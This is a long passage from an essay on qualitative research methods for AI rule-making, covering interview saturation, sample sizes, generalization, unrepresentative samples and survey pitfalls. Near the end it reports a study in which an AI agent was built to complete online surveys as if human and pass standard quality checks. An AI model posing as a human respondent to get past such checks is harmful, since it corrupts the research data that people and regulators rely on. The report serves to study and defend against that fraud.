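Defenders of small studies can fairly object that researchers rarely recruit interviewees at random. With a purposive sample, they can recruit from groups where a problem is more common. If a harm affects 1% of all users but 30% of the members of a support group, 12 interviews with members have a 99% chance of including at least one person affected. In one of van Rijnsoever's simulations, described by Sim and colleagues, there were 101 codes, most of them fairly rare. Finding every code took more than 1,000 participants when they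 were selected at random, but only 46 when each new participant was sure to add at least one code.

Researchers can't know in advance whether the next person will say something new. Purposive sampling works well for studying a harm that someone has already noticed, because researchers can find its victims through a clinic or a support group. It is weaker for discovering a harm that nobody has thought of, because researchers don't know where to look.

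Recruitment can also make a sample less informative than its size suggests. The formula assumes that what one participant says is independent of what the others say. Sim and colleagues point out that snowball sampling almost guarantees that this assumption is false, since participants often know each other. In the extreme case, where the friends in each group all share the same views, interviewing 30 people from ten groups gives no more information than interviewing ten independent participants. The chance of hearing a view held by one person in ten then falls from 96% to 65%.

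### Whether themes are there to be found

In 2015 Fugard and Potts proposed using this kind of calculation to plan qualitative studies. Their tables give the number of participants a researcher needs to find a theme a given number of times with a chosen level of confidence. Emmel, Hammersley, Byrne, and Braun and Clarke criticized the proposal in the *International Journal of Social Research Methodology*, and Fugard and Potts replied there twice.

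One practical objection is that researchers can't use the tables without knowing how common a theme is before the study, and in exploratory work nobody knows what the themes will be. Hammersley adds that qualitative researchers often care less about how many people they interview than about which ones. Hennink and Kaiser, who are much more open to using numbers than Braun and Clarke, also reject the statistical models and worry that the models lend studies a "misleading veil of scientific authenticity".

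Byrne's more fundamental objection is that the formula treats a theme as something each participant either has or lacks, like a blood type. Braun and Clarke think this misunderstands what a theme is. They distinguish several kinds of thematic analysis, the family of methods that produces themes from coded passages. Some analysts fix a codebook early and check that different coders apply it in the same way. In Braun and Clarke's own version, reflexive thematic analysis, the analyst keeps revising the codes, and a theme is an interpretation the analyst builds from them. They hold that meaning comes from a researcher with particular knowledge and theories engaging with the data. A different researcher, or the same one a year later, could always see something new in the same transcripts, so the analysis never reaches a point where there is nothing left to find.

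They also criticize the saturation tests on more practical grounds. Many of the "themes" in those tests are topics, such as "cleanliness of facilities". If researchers ask everyone about a topic and then count it as a theme, they will reach saturation almost automatically. This criticism seems right whatever one's view of the nature of meaning. If an interviewer asks every participant about privacy, trust and cost, codes with those names will probably all appear in the first interview. That is very little evidence about whether later participants had anything new to say.

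Guest and colleagues partly anticipated the deeper objection. They accept that opinions differ from facts such as the names of plants, but argue that people in similar circumstances share experiences, and that these experiences are real whoever does the analysis. For example, many of the women they interviewed were afraid that the media would expose them as sex workers. This fear is unlikely to have existed only in the analysts' interpretation.

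Braun and Clarke concede that saturation can make sense when the interviews are structured, the participants are similar and the codes stick to fairly obvious meanings. Its supporters have to accept that their tests apply best to simple codes.

For a rule-writer, how many interviews are enough depends on the finding. One AI companion user told Eom and colleagues that being switched to a safety response felt like a punishment. This is a direct report of an event and a feeling, so it makes sense to ask how many users researchers would have to interview before hearing of such a case. But an analyst might then use this and other passages to build a theme called "safety as rejection", while another might read the same passages as frustration with unreliable software. Thirty more interviews might not settle which reading is better, so the rule-writer would do better to read the passages and see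 whether the theme fits them than to argue about the number of interviews.

The detection formula is a poor tool for planning an exploratory study, for the reasons the critics give, but it is a good check on the argument that a harm must be rare or imaginary because nobody in a small study mentioned it. Anyone who argues this already treats harms as things that participants either report or don't, so they can't object to the formula on that ground.

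### Fixing the number in advance

Sim and colleagues extend the criticism to every method of choosing a sample size before a study starts. They note that rules of thumb vary widely, with recommendations for grounded theory ranging from five to 35 participants. Numbers from earlier tests may not apply to other topics and participants, and the statistical formulas need information that researchers don't have. They argue that in exploratory research it is illogical to specify how many people it takes to understand something that is still unknown. They would rather researchers give funders a provisional upper limit and explain how they will decide when to stop.

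Guest and colleagues argue that an imperfect guideline is better than none, because funders and research protocols often demand a number and applied researchers are often stuck with the one they promised. A fixed number can also make the findings easier to trust. Researchers who decide when to stop while looking at the results can stop once the interviews support the conclusion they hoped for. Even honest researchers can do this, because a satisfying pattern feels like a natural place to finish. Setting the number beforehand removes that temptation, but it can also end a study too early. A sensible compromise would be a fixed minimum, with a commitment to continue if the last few interviews are still bringing up important new material.

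Malterud, Siersma and Guassora proposed an alternative called information power in 2016. The more relevant information each participant provides, the fewer participants a study needs. They name five things that determine this:

- how narrow the study's aim is
- how closely the participants' experience matches that aim
- how much established theory the researchers can draw on
- how good the conversation in the interviews is
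- whether the researchers analyse a few cases in depth or compare many

By this standard, *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, with 16 participants, comes closer to having enough for its question than Ganesh and colleagues' radiology study, with 22. All 16 had dated AI companions, the subject was narrow, and the researchers had diaries as well as interviews. The radiology study covered everything from buying AI tools to monitoring them, in more than one country's health system, so fewer participants informed each part of it.

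Braun and Clarke like the concept, though they seem to value it partly because the name sounds concrete enough to satisfy reviewers who want a number. Sim and colleagues are more critical, and doubt that the five factors work the same way for every method. For example, Malterud and colleagues hold that an interviewer who never challenges a participant risks learning only what was already known, but some narrative interviewers deliberately say almost nothing after the first question. Sim and colleagues also argue that the factors can interact, so a researcher can't just add them up.

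Information power also gives researchers no clear point at which to stop interviewing. A team can always claim that its participants were unusually informative, and readers have no figure to check. Information power is still the more useful idea for someone reading a finished study, because it directs attention to who the participants were and what they talked about.

### What papers actually report

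Few researchers follow any of this advice closely. Hennink and Kaiser cite a 2018 review of 15 years of interview studies in health journals. Most of the articles gave no reason for their sample size. Saturation made up 55% of the reasons given, but none of the researchers who claimed it backed the claim with evidence from their own study. A separate review of 83 qualitative studies found none that explained what it meant by the term.

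Management studies have larger samples but explain their size just as rarely. *How many interviews do I need?* (2026) examined 562 interview studies from six leading journals. The number of interviews ranged from 2 to 682, with a median of 46, and 84% of the articles didn't explicitly justify it. The researchers expected studies at several levels of an organisation to need more interviews than studies at one level, but found little difference. The median was 59 interviews in North American journals and 40 in European ones, which suggests that local custom has some influence on how many interviews count as enough.

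Computing is closer to AI. De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Interviews Are Enough in a Software Engineering Study?*, collected 427 papers and found an average of about 17 participants, with fewer than 25 in four papers out of five. They then closely read 14 papers, chosen to cover the whole range of sample sizes, and found that only four discussed saturation. Because of how the 14 were chosen, this doesn't give a reliable percentage for the field, but it shows that researchers can publish in good venues without discussing saturation. Many of the samples seem to have been as large as the researchers could manage, since senior engineers are busy and companies restrict access to them.

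Some recent papers on how people use technology defend their sample sizes, with varying success. For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), researchers watched 31 people try to complete tasks with AI agents and then interviewed them. They justified the sample by noting that 12 is the most common size at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, and that other studies found saturation within 12 to 24 interviews. Neither fact shows that 31 was enough for this study, and the common size at a conference only shows what reviewers accept. The sample was still probably large enough for its purpose, because a barrier that stops many users will show up quickly when researchers watch 31 people work.

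*Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (2025), a study of people working with privacy-protected Wikipedia data, reports that the researchers began to reach saturation "after about 12" sessions and held three more to confirm it. Three more sessions are a real check for missing common ideas but a very weak one for rare ideas. If 5% of people would raise an issue, there is an 86% chance that none of three more participants will.

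A paper on how people share fitness data, *It just kind of shows that I went somewhere* (2026), justifies its number of interviews with the kind of evidence the health articles lacked. The researchers recorded how many new codes came from each interview, and found only one in the last five. But the codebook had three levels, with 11 broad codes, 58 middle ones and 130 narrow ones, and the researchers counted only the middle ones. A count of the narrow codes might have kept rising for longer.

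All three of these papers used reflexive thematic analysis, the method for which Braun and Clarke reject saturation. Combining this method with saturation is probably common. *How to Analyse Interviews* (2026) calls thematic analysis by far the most popular qualitative method in human-computer interaction. It also quotes Braun and Clarke's complaint, "Where is that in our paper?", about researchers who cite them and then report codebooks and agreement scores. Readers can still learn from the fitness researchers' count, whatever the method is called, but the mismatch suggests that some authors cite methods and saturation out of habit.

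Even a numerical rule can produce an empty claim of saturation. *Knowledge-Based Support for Adhesive Selection* (2023) drew on interviews with four people about software that helps users choose a glue. The first interview produced 15 codes, and the next three added eight, two and one. The researchers declared saturation because the fourth interview added only 4% of the 26 codes, below their 5% threshold. Hennink and Kaiser describe rules of this kind as starting with an initial batch of perhaps six interviews and then checking whether the next two or three add anything. By that standard, the researchers stopped before the check could begin. The four interviews may well have been useful for improving the software, and the paper would have been more convincing if it had claimed only that.

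*Q-Sat AI* (2025), which presents a machine-learning tool to help researchers judge saturation, argues that these judgements are entirely subjective and that this makes qualitative research less credible. The adhesive study shows that a formula doesn't remove the judgement, because researchers still decide what to count as a code and when to start counting.

### What "we reached saturation" is worth

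Interviews reach saturation when they stop producing new ideas. A claim that something exists doesn't need saturation, because one well-documented case is enough to establish it, and a regulator shouldn't discount that case because the team stopped early. Saturation also doesn't help show how common a view is, because it doesn't measure how many people hold it.

Saturation is most useful for judging whether a study has covered the range of common views. Suppose a hospital association wants to know what worries nurses about a tool that predicts which patients will get worse. Researchers interview 20 nurses from hospitals of different sizes and publish a table showing that the last six interviews added only minor variations on earlier codes. The association can be fairly confident that it has the main worries of nurses like these. Guest and colleagues' results support this, since they found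 nearly all the common codes in 12 interviews with people who were similar to one another. If the researchers had written only "we reached saturation", without the table, the association should give that claim almost no weight and look at who the nurses were and what they were asked.

The claim is weakest as evidence that a problem doesn't exist. If no nurse in the study mentioned that the tool fails for patients with a rare blood disorder, that is very little evidence that it works for them. Few of the 20 nurses will have treated such a patient, and those who have may not have noticed the failure. The association would have to check the tool's records or consult specialists in the disorder. It could also ask the researchers whether they looked for nurses whose experience might contradict the findings so far, as Glaser and Strauss would have wanted. If they did, that would be better evidence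 that the list is complete than five more interviews with nurses from the same wards.

Saturation also goes out of date. Among the security papers that de Souza Santos and colleagues read, one acknowledged that it had not reached saturation and argued that the idea has limited value when attackers keep changing their behaviour. The same applies to AI products, which companies update often. If interviews about a chatbot reached saturation in 2024, a regulator in 2026 knows roughly what more interviews with those users would have shown about the 2024 version, but not necessarily what they would show about the current one.

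## Can findings from thirty people be applied to millions?

Suppose researchers interview 30 users of a chatbot and hear everything that similar users are likely to tell them. A regulator writing rules for the chatbot's 100 million users still has to decide whether any of the findings apply to the others.

*Generalization in quantitative and qualitative research* (Polit and Beck, 2010) describes three ways to generalize findings, taken from a 1993 article by Firestone. Researchers can use a sample to estimate how common a view is in a population. They can use cases to build a theory, then apply it to people they never interviewed. Or a reader can compare a study's setting with another and judge whether the findings would hold there. Thirty interviews are usually poor evidence of how common a view is. They can be decent evidence for a theory or a comparison of settings, but only if researchers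 do some work that many skip.

### From a sample to a population

In the most favourable case, researchers draw 30 users at random and all 30 agree to talk. Say 12 of them have hidden their AI use from an employer. The best estimate for all users is then 40%, and the usual formula for the margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share in the sample and n is the number of people. Here the margin is 17.5 percentage points either way. Wilson's method, which works better in small samples, gives a range of about 25% to 58%. This is a 95% interval, meaning that if many teams each drew 30 users and calculated a range in this way, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true share.

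So the regulator can't tell whether a quarter of users hide their AI use or more than half. Even a majority in the sample may be a minority in the population. If 18 of the 30 held some view, the 95% confidence interval would run from 42% to 75%, and at least 21 would have to hold it for the whole interval to lie above half. Comparisons between groups are even less certain. If 9 of 15 doctors and 6 of 15 nurses distrust a tool, the true rate of distrust could be anywhere from 55 points higher among doctors to 15 points lower.

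Even if none of the 30 participants mentions a problem, close to 10% of users could still have it. If a problem affects 9.5% of users, there is a 5% chance that a random sample of 30 will include nobody who has it.

Small (2009) calculates in *How many cases do I need?* that to get within five percentage points on a single yes-or-no question, a researcher needs 385 people from a population of two million, and 278 even from a population of 1,000. Longer interviews don't make up for having too few people. Small imagines finding a woman who matches the average American in age, schooling and income, and asking her whether Turkey should join the European Union. We would learn a great deal about her from another 200 hours of interviews, but nothing more about what the average American thinks. The same problem applies to a regulator who picks one "typical" hospital and studies it closely.

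Some people also refuse to take part. In another of Small's examples, a student phones 100 people at random, 60 hang up, and she ends up with 35 interviews. If 14 of the 35 held a view, that would again be 40%. But the views of the other 65 are unknown, so the true share among the 100 could be anywhere from 14% to 79%. People who will talk to a stranger for two hours may well differ from people who hang up.

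Even these wide intervals don't apply to most small qualitative studies, because they account for chance in random sampling and most of these studies choose participants purposively. Suppose 5% of a company's staff use AI heavily, and a researcher recruits 15 heavy users and 15 light users so that she hears from both groups. If 60% of heavy users and 20% of light users worry about losing their skills, and the sample matches these shares exactly, then 9 heavy users and 3 light users will mention the worry, which is again 12 out of 30. The true share among all staff is 22%, outside the interval of 25% to 58%. Recruiting 300 people in the same way would narrow the interval to about 35% to 46%, which is even further from the true share.

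She could correct for this by giving the light users 95% of the weight. But then her findings would depend almost entirely on 15 people, whom she also didn't choose at random.

Defenders of qualitative research can reply that surveys rarely meet the standard either. Polit and Beck call random sampling a myth in quantitative health research, because most studies don't attempt it and people refuse to take part in those that do. They also mention the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936, which had an enormous sample and wrongly predicted that Alfred Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt. This is a good reason to be suspicious of many surveys, but it doesn't make the percentages in an interview study more believable.

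### Why 48 people in focus groups can count as 24

The 48 people in eight focus groups of six don't give 48 independent answers, because organisers often put similar people together and the members react to each other. If the first speaker describes a frightening experience with a chatbot, the other five may express worries they wouldn't have raised alone.

Survey statisticians have a correction for samples that come in clusters, such as pupils from the same schools, and it works for focus groups too. The effective number of participants is

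n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of people, m is the number in each group, and ρ (rho) is the within-group correlation. This correlation is 0 if members of a group are no more alike than people from different groups, and 1 if everyone in a group gives the same answer. With 48 people in groups of six and a correlation of 0.2, the formula gives 48 / (1 + 5 × 0.2), or 24. The margin of error around a figure of 40% grows from 14 points to 20. Larger groups make matters worse, since four groups of 12 would carry the information of only 15 people.

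Researchers seldom know the correlation for their own question, and eight groups are too few to estimate it well, so the formula is more useful for seeing how fragile a count is than for producing an exact number. It applies only to counts and doesn't reduce the value of the objections people raise when they argue. A citizens' jury reaches its verdict together, so the verdict is closer to one observation than to a dozen, and a second jury's disagreement matters a good deal.

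### From cases to a theory

Small thinks a researcher with 35 interviews should stop trying to make them representative and instead treat them as 35 cases, using each one to test and refine an explanation, much as in grounded theory. He takes this approach from Robert Yin's work on case studies. Yin calls it analytic generalization. In his definition, reproduced by BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods, researchers first show how their findings bear on a theory, and then use the theory to identify other situations where similar events might occur.

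An AI companion user told Eom and colleagues that a safety response felt like a punishment. Small prefers hypotheses that contain a condition to claims about what most users feel. Here, the hypothesis might be that a safety response feels like a punishment when the user has just confided something. To test it, researchers could interview more people who received a safety response after confiding in a chatbot, and others who received one after asking a factual question, such as the dose of a medicine. If the hypothesis is right, the first group should also feel punished, while the second should be irritated but not hurt. If the second group is just as hurt, the researchers need a different explanation.

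An explanation that held up through several rounds of testing would be useful to a company with millions of users, even without percentages. The company could find the places in its product where a user confides something and gets a safety response, and try gentler wording there first.

The most serious objection, which Smaling (2003) raises in *Inductive, analogical, and communicative generalization*, is that many studies never arrive at a theory and produce only a description or a list of types. When a study does offer a theory, it hardly ever specifies the cases and circumstances in which the theory holds, so a reader can't tell how far to apply it. Polit and Beck also cite bad habits that other critics have noticed among qualitative researchers, such as stopping at the first satisfying insight and forcing the findings into a neat pattern.

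Yin would reply that researchers discover a theory's limits by searching for contrasting cases. That seems right, but it helps only if they do the search. A team that asks 20 people the same questions and then proposes a theory in its discussion section has a hypothesis it hasn't tested.

Small also claims too much for the method. He describes an imaginary researcher who runs dozens of experiments on whether the fear of confirming a stereotype lowers test scores, and suggests that a well-chosen series of interviews would deserve the same confidence. But the experimenter decides which students are told they are taking an IQ test, while an interviewer can't decide who confides in a chatbot and has to rely on what people believe about the causes of their own feelings. A series of interviews can rule out some bad explanations, but a company should still run an experiment before it redesigns anything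 expensive.

### From one setting to another

Guba (1981), in *Criteria for Assessing the Trustworthiness of Naturalistic Inquiries*, gave an early account of transferability, which he and Yvonna Lincoln developed further in a 1985 book. He held that research on human behaviour can produce only working hypotheses, not truths that hold at all times and in all places. These hypotheses may transfer from one setting to another if the two are similar enough. Judging the similarity takes a "thick description" of both settings, detailed enough to compare them. Even then, Guba advised testing the finding in the new setting.

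Surveys need this kind of reasoning too. Polit and Beck imagine a health survey of a random sample of women in Ohio. Researchers can use statistics to extend the results to all women in Ohio, but a reader who wants to apply them to women in Australia or rural China, or to men in Ohio, has to judge how similar those people are to the women surveyed in the ways that matter.

Smaling offers criteria for such judgements. Having many similarities and few differences between two cases helps, but the relevance of each one matters more. For example, if a way of organising work succeeds in one organisation, equally cooperative staff in a second give some reason to expect it to succeed there too, while having the same wallpaper is irrelevant.

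A small rural hospital could use these criteria to read Ganesh and colleagues' radiology interviews, in which nearly all the American participants came from academic medical centres. The hospital may buy the same tools and answer to the same regulator, but it probably has no data scientists. That difference matters a lot for findings about who should monitor the tools but much less for a complaint that a tool's display is confusing, so the hospital could reasonably act on the complaint and ignore the advice on monitoring.

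Papers often leave out the details readers need to compare a study's participants with other groups. Polit and Beck checked more than 1,000 articles in leading nursing journals. Nearly half didn't give the participants' average age, and two-thirds didn't describe their race or ethnicity. Qualitative papers omitted such details more often than quantitative ones, even though qualitative researchers recommend thick description (detailed accounts of participants and settings).

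Guba had in mind a reader thinking about one setting, but a national regulator writes rules for thousands of hospitals or schools and can't compare each one with the study. Smith (2017) says it is a misunderstanding to claim that qualitative research lacks generalizability, and lists transferability as one of four ways it can generalise. That is fair, but a regulator still shouldn't assume that a finding holds everywhere. The regulator can find the settings that differ most from the study in relevant ways and test the rule there, or it can leave the choice to people who know their own setting, as the makers of the fairness checklist did when they told users to customise it.

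### Who agrees to talk about AI

People with strong feelings about AI are probably more likely to answer a recruitment post. If 5% of users hate a new feature and are ten times as likely to volunteer as everyone else, they will make up about a third of the volunteers. A post in a forum for enthusiasts would skew the sample the other way.

A study's design can also select for enthusiasts. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), researchers showed 18 American ChatGPT users what a language model could infer about them from their past conversations. Only people with a long enough history could take part, so the sample was young and very familiar with AI. The researchers acknowledge this and call their findings exploratory. People who rarely use ChatGPT might find the same inferences much more alarming, or might not care.

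Universities are another common source of participants. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026) reviews tools that use language models to help people track their emotions. Of the 35 studies that reported ages, 33 had participants aged 18 to 25 or 18 to 40, and researchers recruited overwhelmingly on campuses. The review notes that students tend to be better at working around a model's errors, so a tool that suits them may not suit a 70-year-old.

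Interviews with users, however well chosen, leave out everyone who doesn't use AI. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a survey of seven countries, found that people who used AI for emotional support differed notably in their demographics from people who didn't, particularly in Britain and the United States. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025) interviewed Americans who didn't use language models and gave each a personalised demonstration of ChatGPT to find out what they might need from a language model. Non-users matter for AI norms because a hospital or an employer may use AI on people who would never choose to use it themselves.

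Practitioners are an even narrower group. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) recruited AI professionals through LinkedIn for interviews, and warns that active LinkedIn users who agree to join an academic study are a particular subset of the profession. Nearly all the people who tested Microsoft's design guidelines came from one company. By the focus-group formula, thirty engineers, ten from each of three companies, with a within-company correlation of 0.5, provide as much information as between five and six independent engineers. On a question that company policy decides, such as whether lawyers review each release, the correlation is close to 1, and the researchers have in effect asked three companies. All three may also be rich enough to employ lawyers, and a firm of ten people could find it impossible to follow a rule that assumes such staff.

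### Where the participants live

Psychologists have worried for years about samples from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) countries. *WEIRD ICWSM* (2024) cites a 2010 finding by Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan that 96% of participants in psychology research came from these populations, which make up 12% of humanity. Researchers have since done similar counts for computing.

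In *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023), Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues examined papers from FAccT, a leading conference on fairness and accountability in AI, and recalculated an earlier count for CHI. In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024), Peters and Carman reviewed user studies that tested explanations of AI decisions. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023) covers research on how people interact with robots.

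| Field | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CHI, 2016–2020 | 1,076 papers that gave participants' countries | 76% had only Western participants |
| FAccT, 2018–2022 | 128 papers with data on people from known countries | 84% had only Western participants |
| Explainable AI, 2012–2022 | 107 user studies that gave a country or region | 81% had only WEIRD participants |
| Human–robot interaction | 9,977 participants of known nationality | 79% were Western |

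The FAccT figure is the most striking but probably the least relevant to interviews, because 90 of the 128 papers used only existing datasets, such as census and credit records. The same few American datasets kept recurring. Data that researchers had collected themselves, such as through interviews or surveys, were slightly less Western, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The CHI figure is a better guide. *How WEIRD is Usable Privacy and Security Research?* (2023) notes that the share of non-Western samples there had been rising, but more recent work still has the problem. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries, more than most studies do, but all seven were WEIRD.

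A skewed sample does less harm if researchers limit their conclusions to the people they studied. Peters and Carman found that 75 of the 107 studies made at least one claim about people or users in general, and 63 of those 75 had only WEIRD participants. They found no evidence that studies with broader conclusions had more diverse samples. Their test was strict, since one sweeping sentence counted against an otherwise careful paper, but a guideline writer is likely to copy such a sentence if it appears in the abstract. Literature reviews don't reliably correct the problem, since 28 of the 34 that Peters and Carman examined also generalised beyond the people studied. Their earlier review of much the same literature, *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023), found that none of the 27 purely qualitative studies justified its sample size. Peters and Carman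 suggest an easy fix, which is to write "participants preferred" instead of "people prefer".

It is harder to establish whether the skew makes the findings wrong. Peters and Carman argue that it might in studies of how AI decisions should be explained. In psychological studies, participants from countries such as the United States tended to explain behaviour by what was in a person's mind, while participants from countries such as India and China more often cited roles and circumstances. The first group might say that a nurse helps a patient because she is kind, and the second that she helps because it is her job. Nearly nine in ten of the studies Peters and Carman reviewed tested explanations based on the AI system's internal workings, which may suit the first way of thinking better. But they concede that nobody had compared how people in different cultures react to the two kinds of AI explanation,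 so their argument supports running that test but does not yet justify changing the rules.

Septiandri and colleagues cite research showing that a screen lock protects privacy only if people don't share their phones. In India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, it can be socially unacceptable for a woman to refuse to lend hers, so she may need a way to delete things or browse privately. A company that interviewed 30 Americans about chatbot privacy could easily hear nothing about shared phones and conclude that saving every conversation by default is fine.

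### Findings about models that companies have replaced

Guba quotes the psychologist Lee Cronbach's view that generalisations decay like radioactive substances, so that each eventually becomes "more history than science". Generalisations about AI can go out of date before they are published. *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (Pang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 153 CHI papers on language models from 2020 to 2024 and found that researchers overwhelmingly studied closed models, which outsiders can use only through the company that owns them. Nobody can repeat a study of such a model once the company withdraws it.

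Some findings should last longer than others. If interviewees in 2023 complained that a chatbot invented references, they were describing that chatbot, and a regulator should check whether current ones still do it. Ajmani and colleagues' respondents turned to chatbots partly because they feared burdening other people, a fear that existed long before chatbots. Many findings depend on both the technology and concerns that predate it. In a study that showed ChatGPT users what a model could infer about them, the researchers caution that some of their results depend on the software they built, and that a very different system would require a new study. Participants' discomfort at having their health inferred, for example, would probably carry over to a new system, but their opinion of the inferences' accuracy might not.

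A regulator who wants to rely on an older study could ask six people like the original participants to try a current model. If two of them run into the old problem within an hour, it still exists. If none do, the regulator has learned much less, because six people can easily miss a problem that is still common.

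## What do surveys and behavioural data show that interviews do not, and the reverse?

When a regulator asks six people how they use a chatbot, instead of watching them use it, the evidence depends on their memory, honesty and self-knowledge. A survey of thousands of people depends on the same things. Behavioural data, such as usage logs and experimental results, depend on them less, but a log rarely shows why someone did something.

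### Is talk evidence of what people do?

In the 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple to see whether businesses would turn them away. They made 251 visits to hotels, restaurants and campgrounds, and only one business refused to serve them. Six months later LaPiere asked the owners whether they would accept a Chinese guest, and only one said yes.

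Jerolmack and Khan (2014), in *Talk Is Cheap*, retell this story to criticise what they call the attitudinal fallacy, the mistake of inferring how people act from what they say. They think interview and survey researchers routinely make this mistake. Their more recent example is a study by Pager and Quillian, who asked employers about a hypothetical job applicant, a black man with a criminal record. The survey answers suggested that 61.7% of such men would get a call back, but when men like this actually applied, 14.7% did.

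The hotel owners expressed more prejudice than they showed in practice, while the employers expressed less. A rule-writer therefore can't correct interview answers just by assuming that people make themselves look good.

Jerolmack and Khan don't think lying is the main reason that what people say they do differs from what they actually do. They describe an older study of factory workers who exaggerated how often they went to union meetings. The researcher concluded that the workers were unconsciously answering a different question, such as how often they pictured themselves going. A nurse who tells an interviewer that she always checks an AI tool's warnings may likewise be describing what she intends to do.

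Their preferred remedy is ethnography, in which a researcher spends a long time among people and watches what they do. They still think interviews can reveal feelings and moral views and reconstruct events that no researcher could have watched. But they want interviewers either to limit their claims to what people say or to show that this kind of talk has predicted behaviour before.

In *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, Lamont and Swidler (2014) reply that asking only whether attitudes match behaviour is too narrow. They use interviews to learn how people classify others, what they imagine and what makes them feel like good people. They also point out that an observer can miss causes outside the room, such as a prison record or a family who would help in an emergency. With AI, someone may confide in a chatbot because a friend once repeated a secret,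 and an interview might reveal this where observation or logs would not.

Lamont and Swidler admit that people in interviews are under pressure to tell a coherent story, and that in hindsight their lives seem to have had a direction they lacked at the time. In a study of AI companions, a user who explains how she came to depend on one may therefore give a single clear cause for something that had several.

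Tavory (2020) recounts in *Interviews and Inference* that Stephen Vaisey replied by citing a review that put the average correlation between what people say and what they later do at 0.52. Vaisey thought the true figure was probably higher. Suppose half of a hospital's doctors say they will use a new AI tool, and half of all the doctors end up using it. With a correlation of 0.52, 76% of those who said yes would use it, compared with 24% of those who said no, so their answers would predict use far better than guessing.

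But a correlation between what people say and what they do shows only whether those who report more of a behaviour also do more of it, not whether the reported amounts are accurate. Jerolmack and Khan cite research finding that Americans report going to church about twice as often as they really go. If every American reported exactly double the true number, the correlation would be perfect and the estimate of attendance would still be twice too high. So what users say can help a company work out which of them are most likely to switch off a safety feature, but still mislead it badly about how many will.

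Tavory sorts questions by how far the answers can be trusted outside the interview. People are fairly dependable about how, when and with whom something happened. Most know, for example, how they got their first job. Their answers about why it happened need more care. What people say is also a good guide to what they do when the behaviour is itself a kind of talk, as with voting, where Jerolmack and Khan report correlations as high as 0.85.

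One example is a small town in Kansas where people said in public that drinking was wrong, although many of them drank at home. The town voted to stay dry. Interviews there would have been a good guide to how people would vote but a poor guide to how much they drank. Some questions about AI norms resemble the vote. If a regulator wants to know whether parents would support a ban on AI companions for children, their stated opinions are close to what it needs, provided it asks enough parents. It would need other evidence to learn whether the children would obey the ban.

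The student in Mehreen and colleagues' study who admitted hiding their AI use was making a claim about conduct, so Jerolmack and Khan would want someone to check it. The admission still deserves a good deal of trust, because people tend to hide what would embarrass them and this student had little to gain by making it up. I would put less trust in a student's claim to disclose every use of AI.

Despite the dispute, interviews therefore remain fairly credible evidence that something exists, of how people feel, and of the steps by which something happened. They are much less credible as evidence of how interviewees would behave under a new rule, or of how often they do something they know they shouldn't.

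### What can go wrong in a survey

A large survey with a well-chosen sample can measure how common a view is, but only if the respondents are real people who hold a view, understand the question and find their answer among the options.

Many people will form an opinion on the spot when asked for one. For *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), Bishop, Oldendick and colleagues asked Americans about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which didn't exist, and about a third took a position on it. A survey on whether companies should watermark the output of language models could easily collect such opinions. Interviewers can also press people into opinions, as Jerolmack and Khan note, but they can at least ask what the person thinks a watermark is.

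Small changes in the wording of a question can change survey results a lot. In *Experiments in Wording Questions* (1941), Rugg reported that 62% of American respondents said the country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% of those asked the other version said it should forbid them, though both answers would lead to the same law. A legislator with a poll on whether to "forbid" or "not allow" some use of AI should want to see results for both wordings before treating either number as the public's view.

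Researchers also have to write the answer options before they know what respondents care about. After the 2008 presidential election, the Pew Research Center asked American voters which issue had mattered most to them. Among voters given a list of five issues that included the economy, 58% chose the economy and 8% gave an answer that wasn't on the list. Among those who had to answer in their own words, 35% named the economy and 43% gave an answer that wasn't on the list.

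One of the best reasons to do interviews before a survey is to find answers that researchers might not have thought to offer. Varadarajan and colleagues used Reddit posts to come up with the option about not wanting to burden anyone. If they had guessed at the reasons, they might have offered only cost, convenience and privacy, and respondents would have picked among those.

Interviews can also reveal that a questionnaire doesn't work. Einola and Alvesson (2020), in *Behind the Numbers*, report that many respondents found standard measures used in research on organisations ambiguous, irrelevant or misleading. The survey data alone would not have shown this, because people can tick a box even when the question confuses them.

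Some respondents understand a survey question but don't know themselves well enough to answer it precisely. In *Limited Self-knowledge and Survey Response Behavior*, Falk, Henkel and colleagues (2025) show that this imprecision can bias researchers' conclusions, and they propose a way to estimate how precise a person's answers are from the pattern of those answers. Questions about dependence on a chatbot seem especially prone to this problem, since people who depend on something are often slow to notice it.

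### Respondents who are not people

Many online surveys use opt-in panels, which anyone can join and which usually pay members small amounts. Some members click at random or lie to qualify for surveys. In a Pew experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to hold a licence to operate a nuclear submarine.

Bogus answers do the most damage to estimates of rare things. Suppose a chatbot harms 1% of its users, and 4% of a survey's respondents are bogus and say yes half the time. The survey will then find that

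0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 50% ≈ 3%

of users have suffered harm, three times the true figure. Recruiting more people from the same panel would only make the researchers more confident in the wrong number. If the true figure were 40%, the same bogus respondents would barely change it. Small interview studies tend to miss rare harms, while online surveys can invent them.

Language models could make this worse. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) describes building an AI agent that completes surveys by itself, gives coherent and plausible answers, and passes a wide range of standard checks. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response came from a human.

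The agent shows that such fraud is possible, but gives little indication of how common it is. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a later study that checked real survey responses for AI-written text. The researchers flagged fewer than 1% of around 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. The thirteenth company accounted for more flagged responses than the other 12 combined, so it matters which company supplied a survey's respondents. Prolific, which sells access to survey participants and so has an interest in a reassuring answer, funded the study and made the detection tool.

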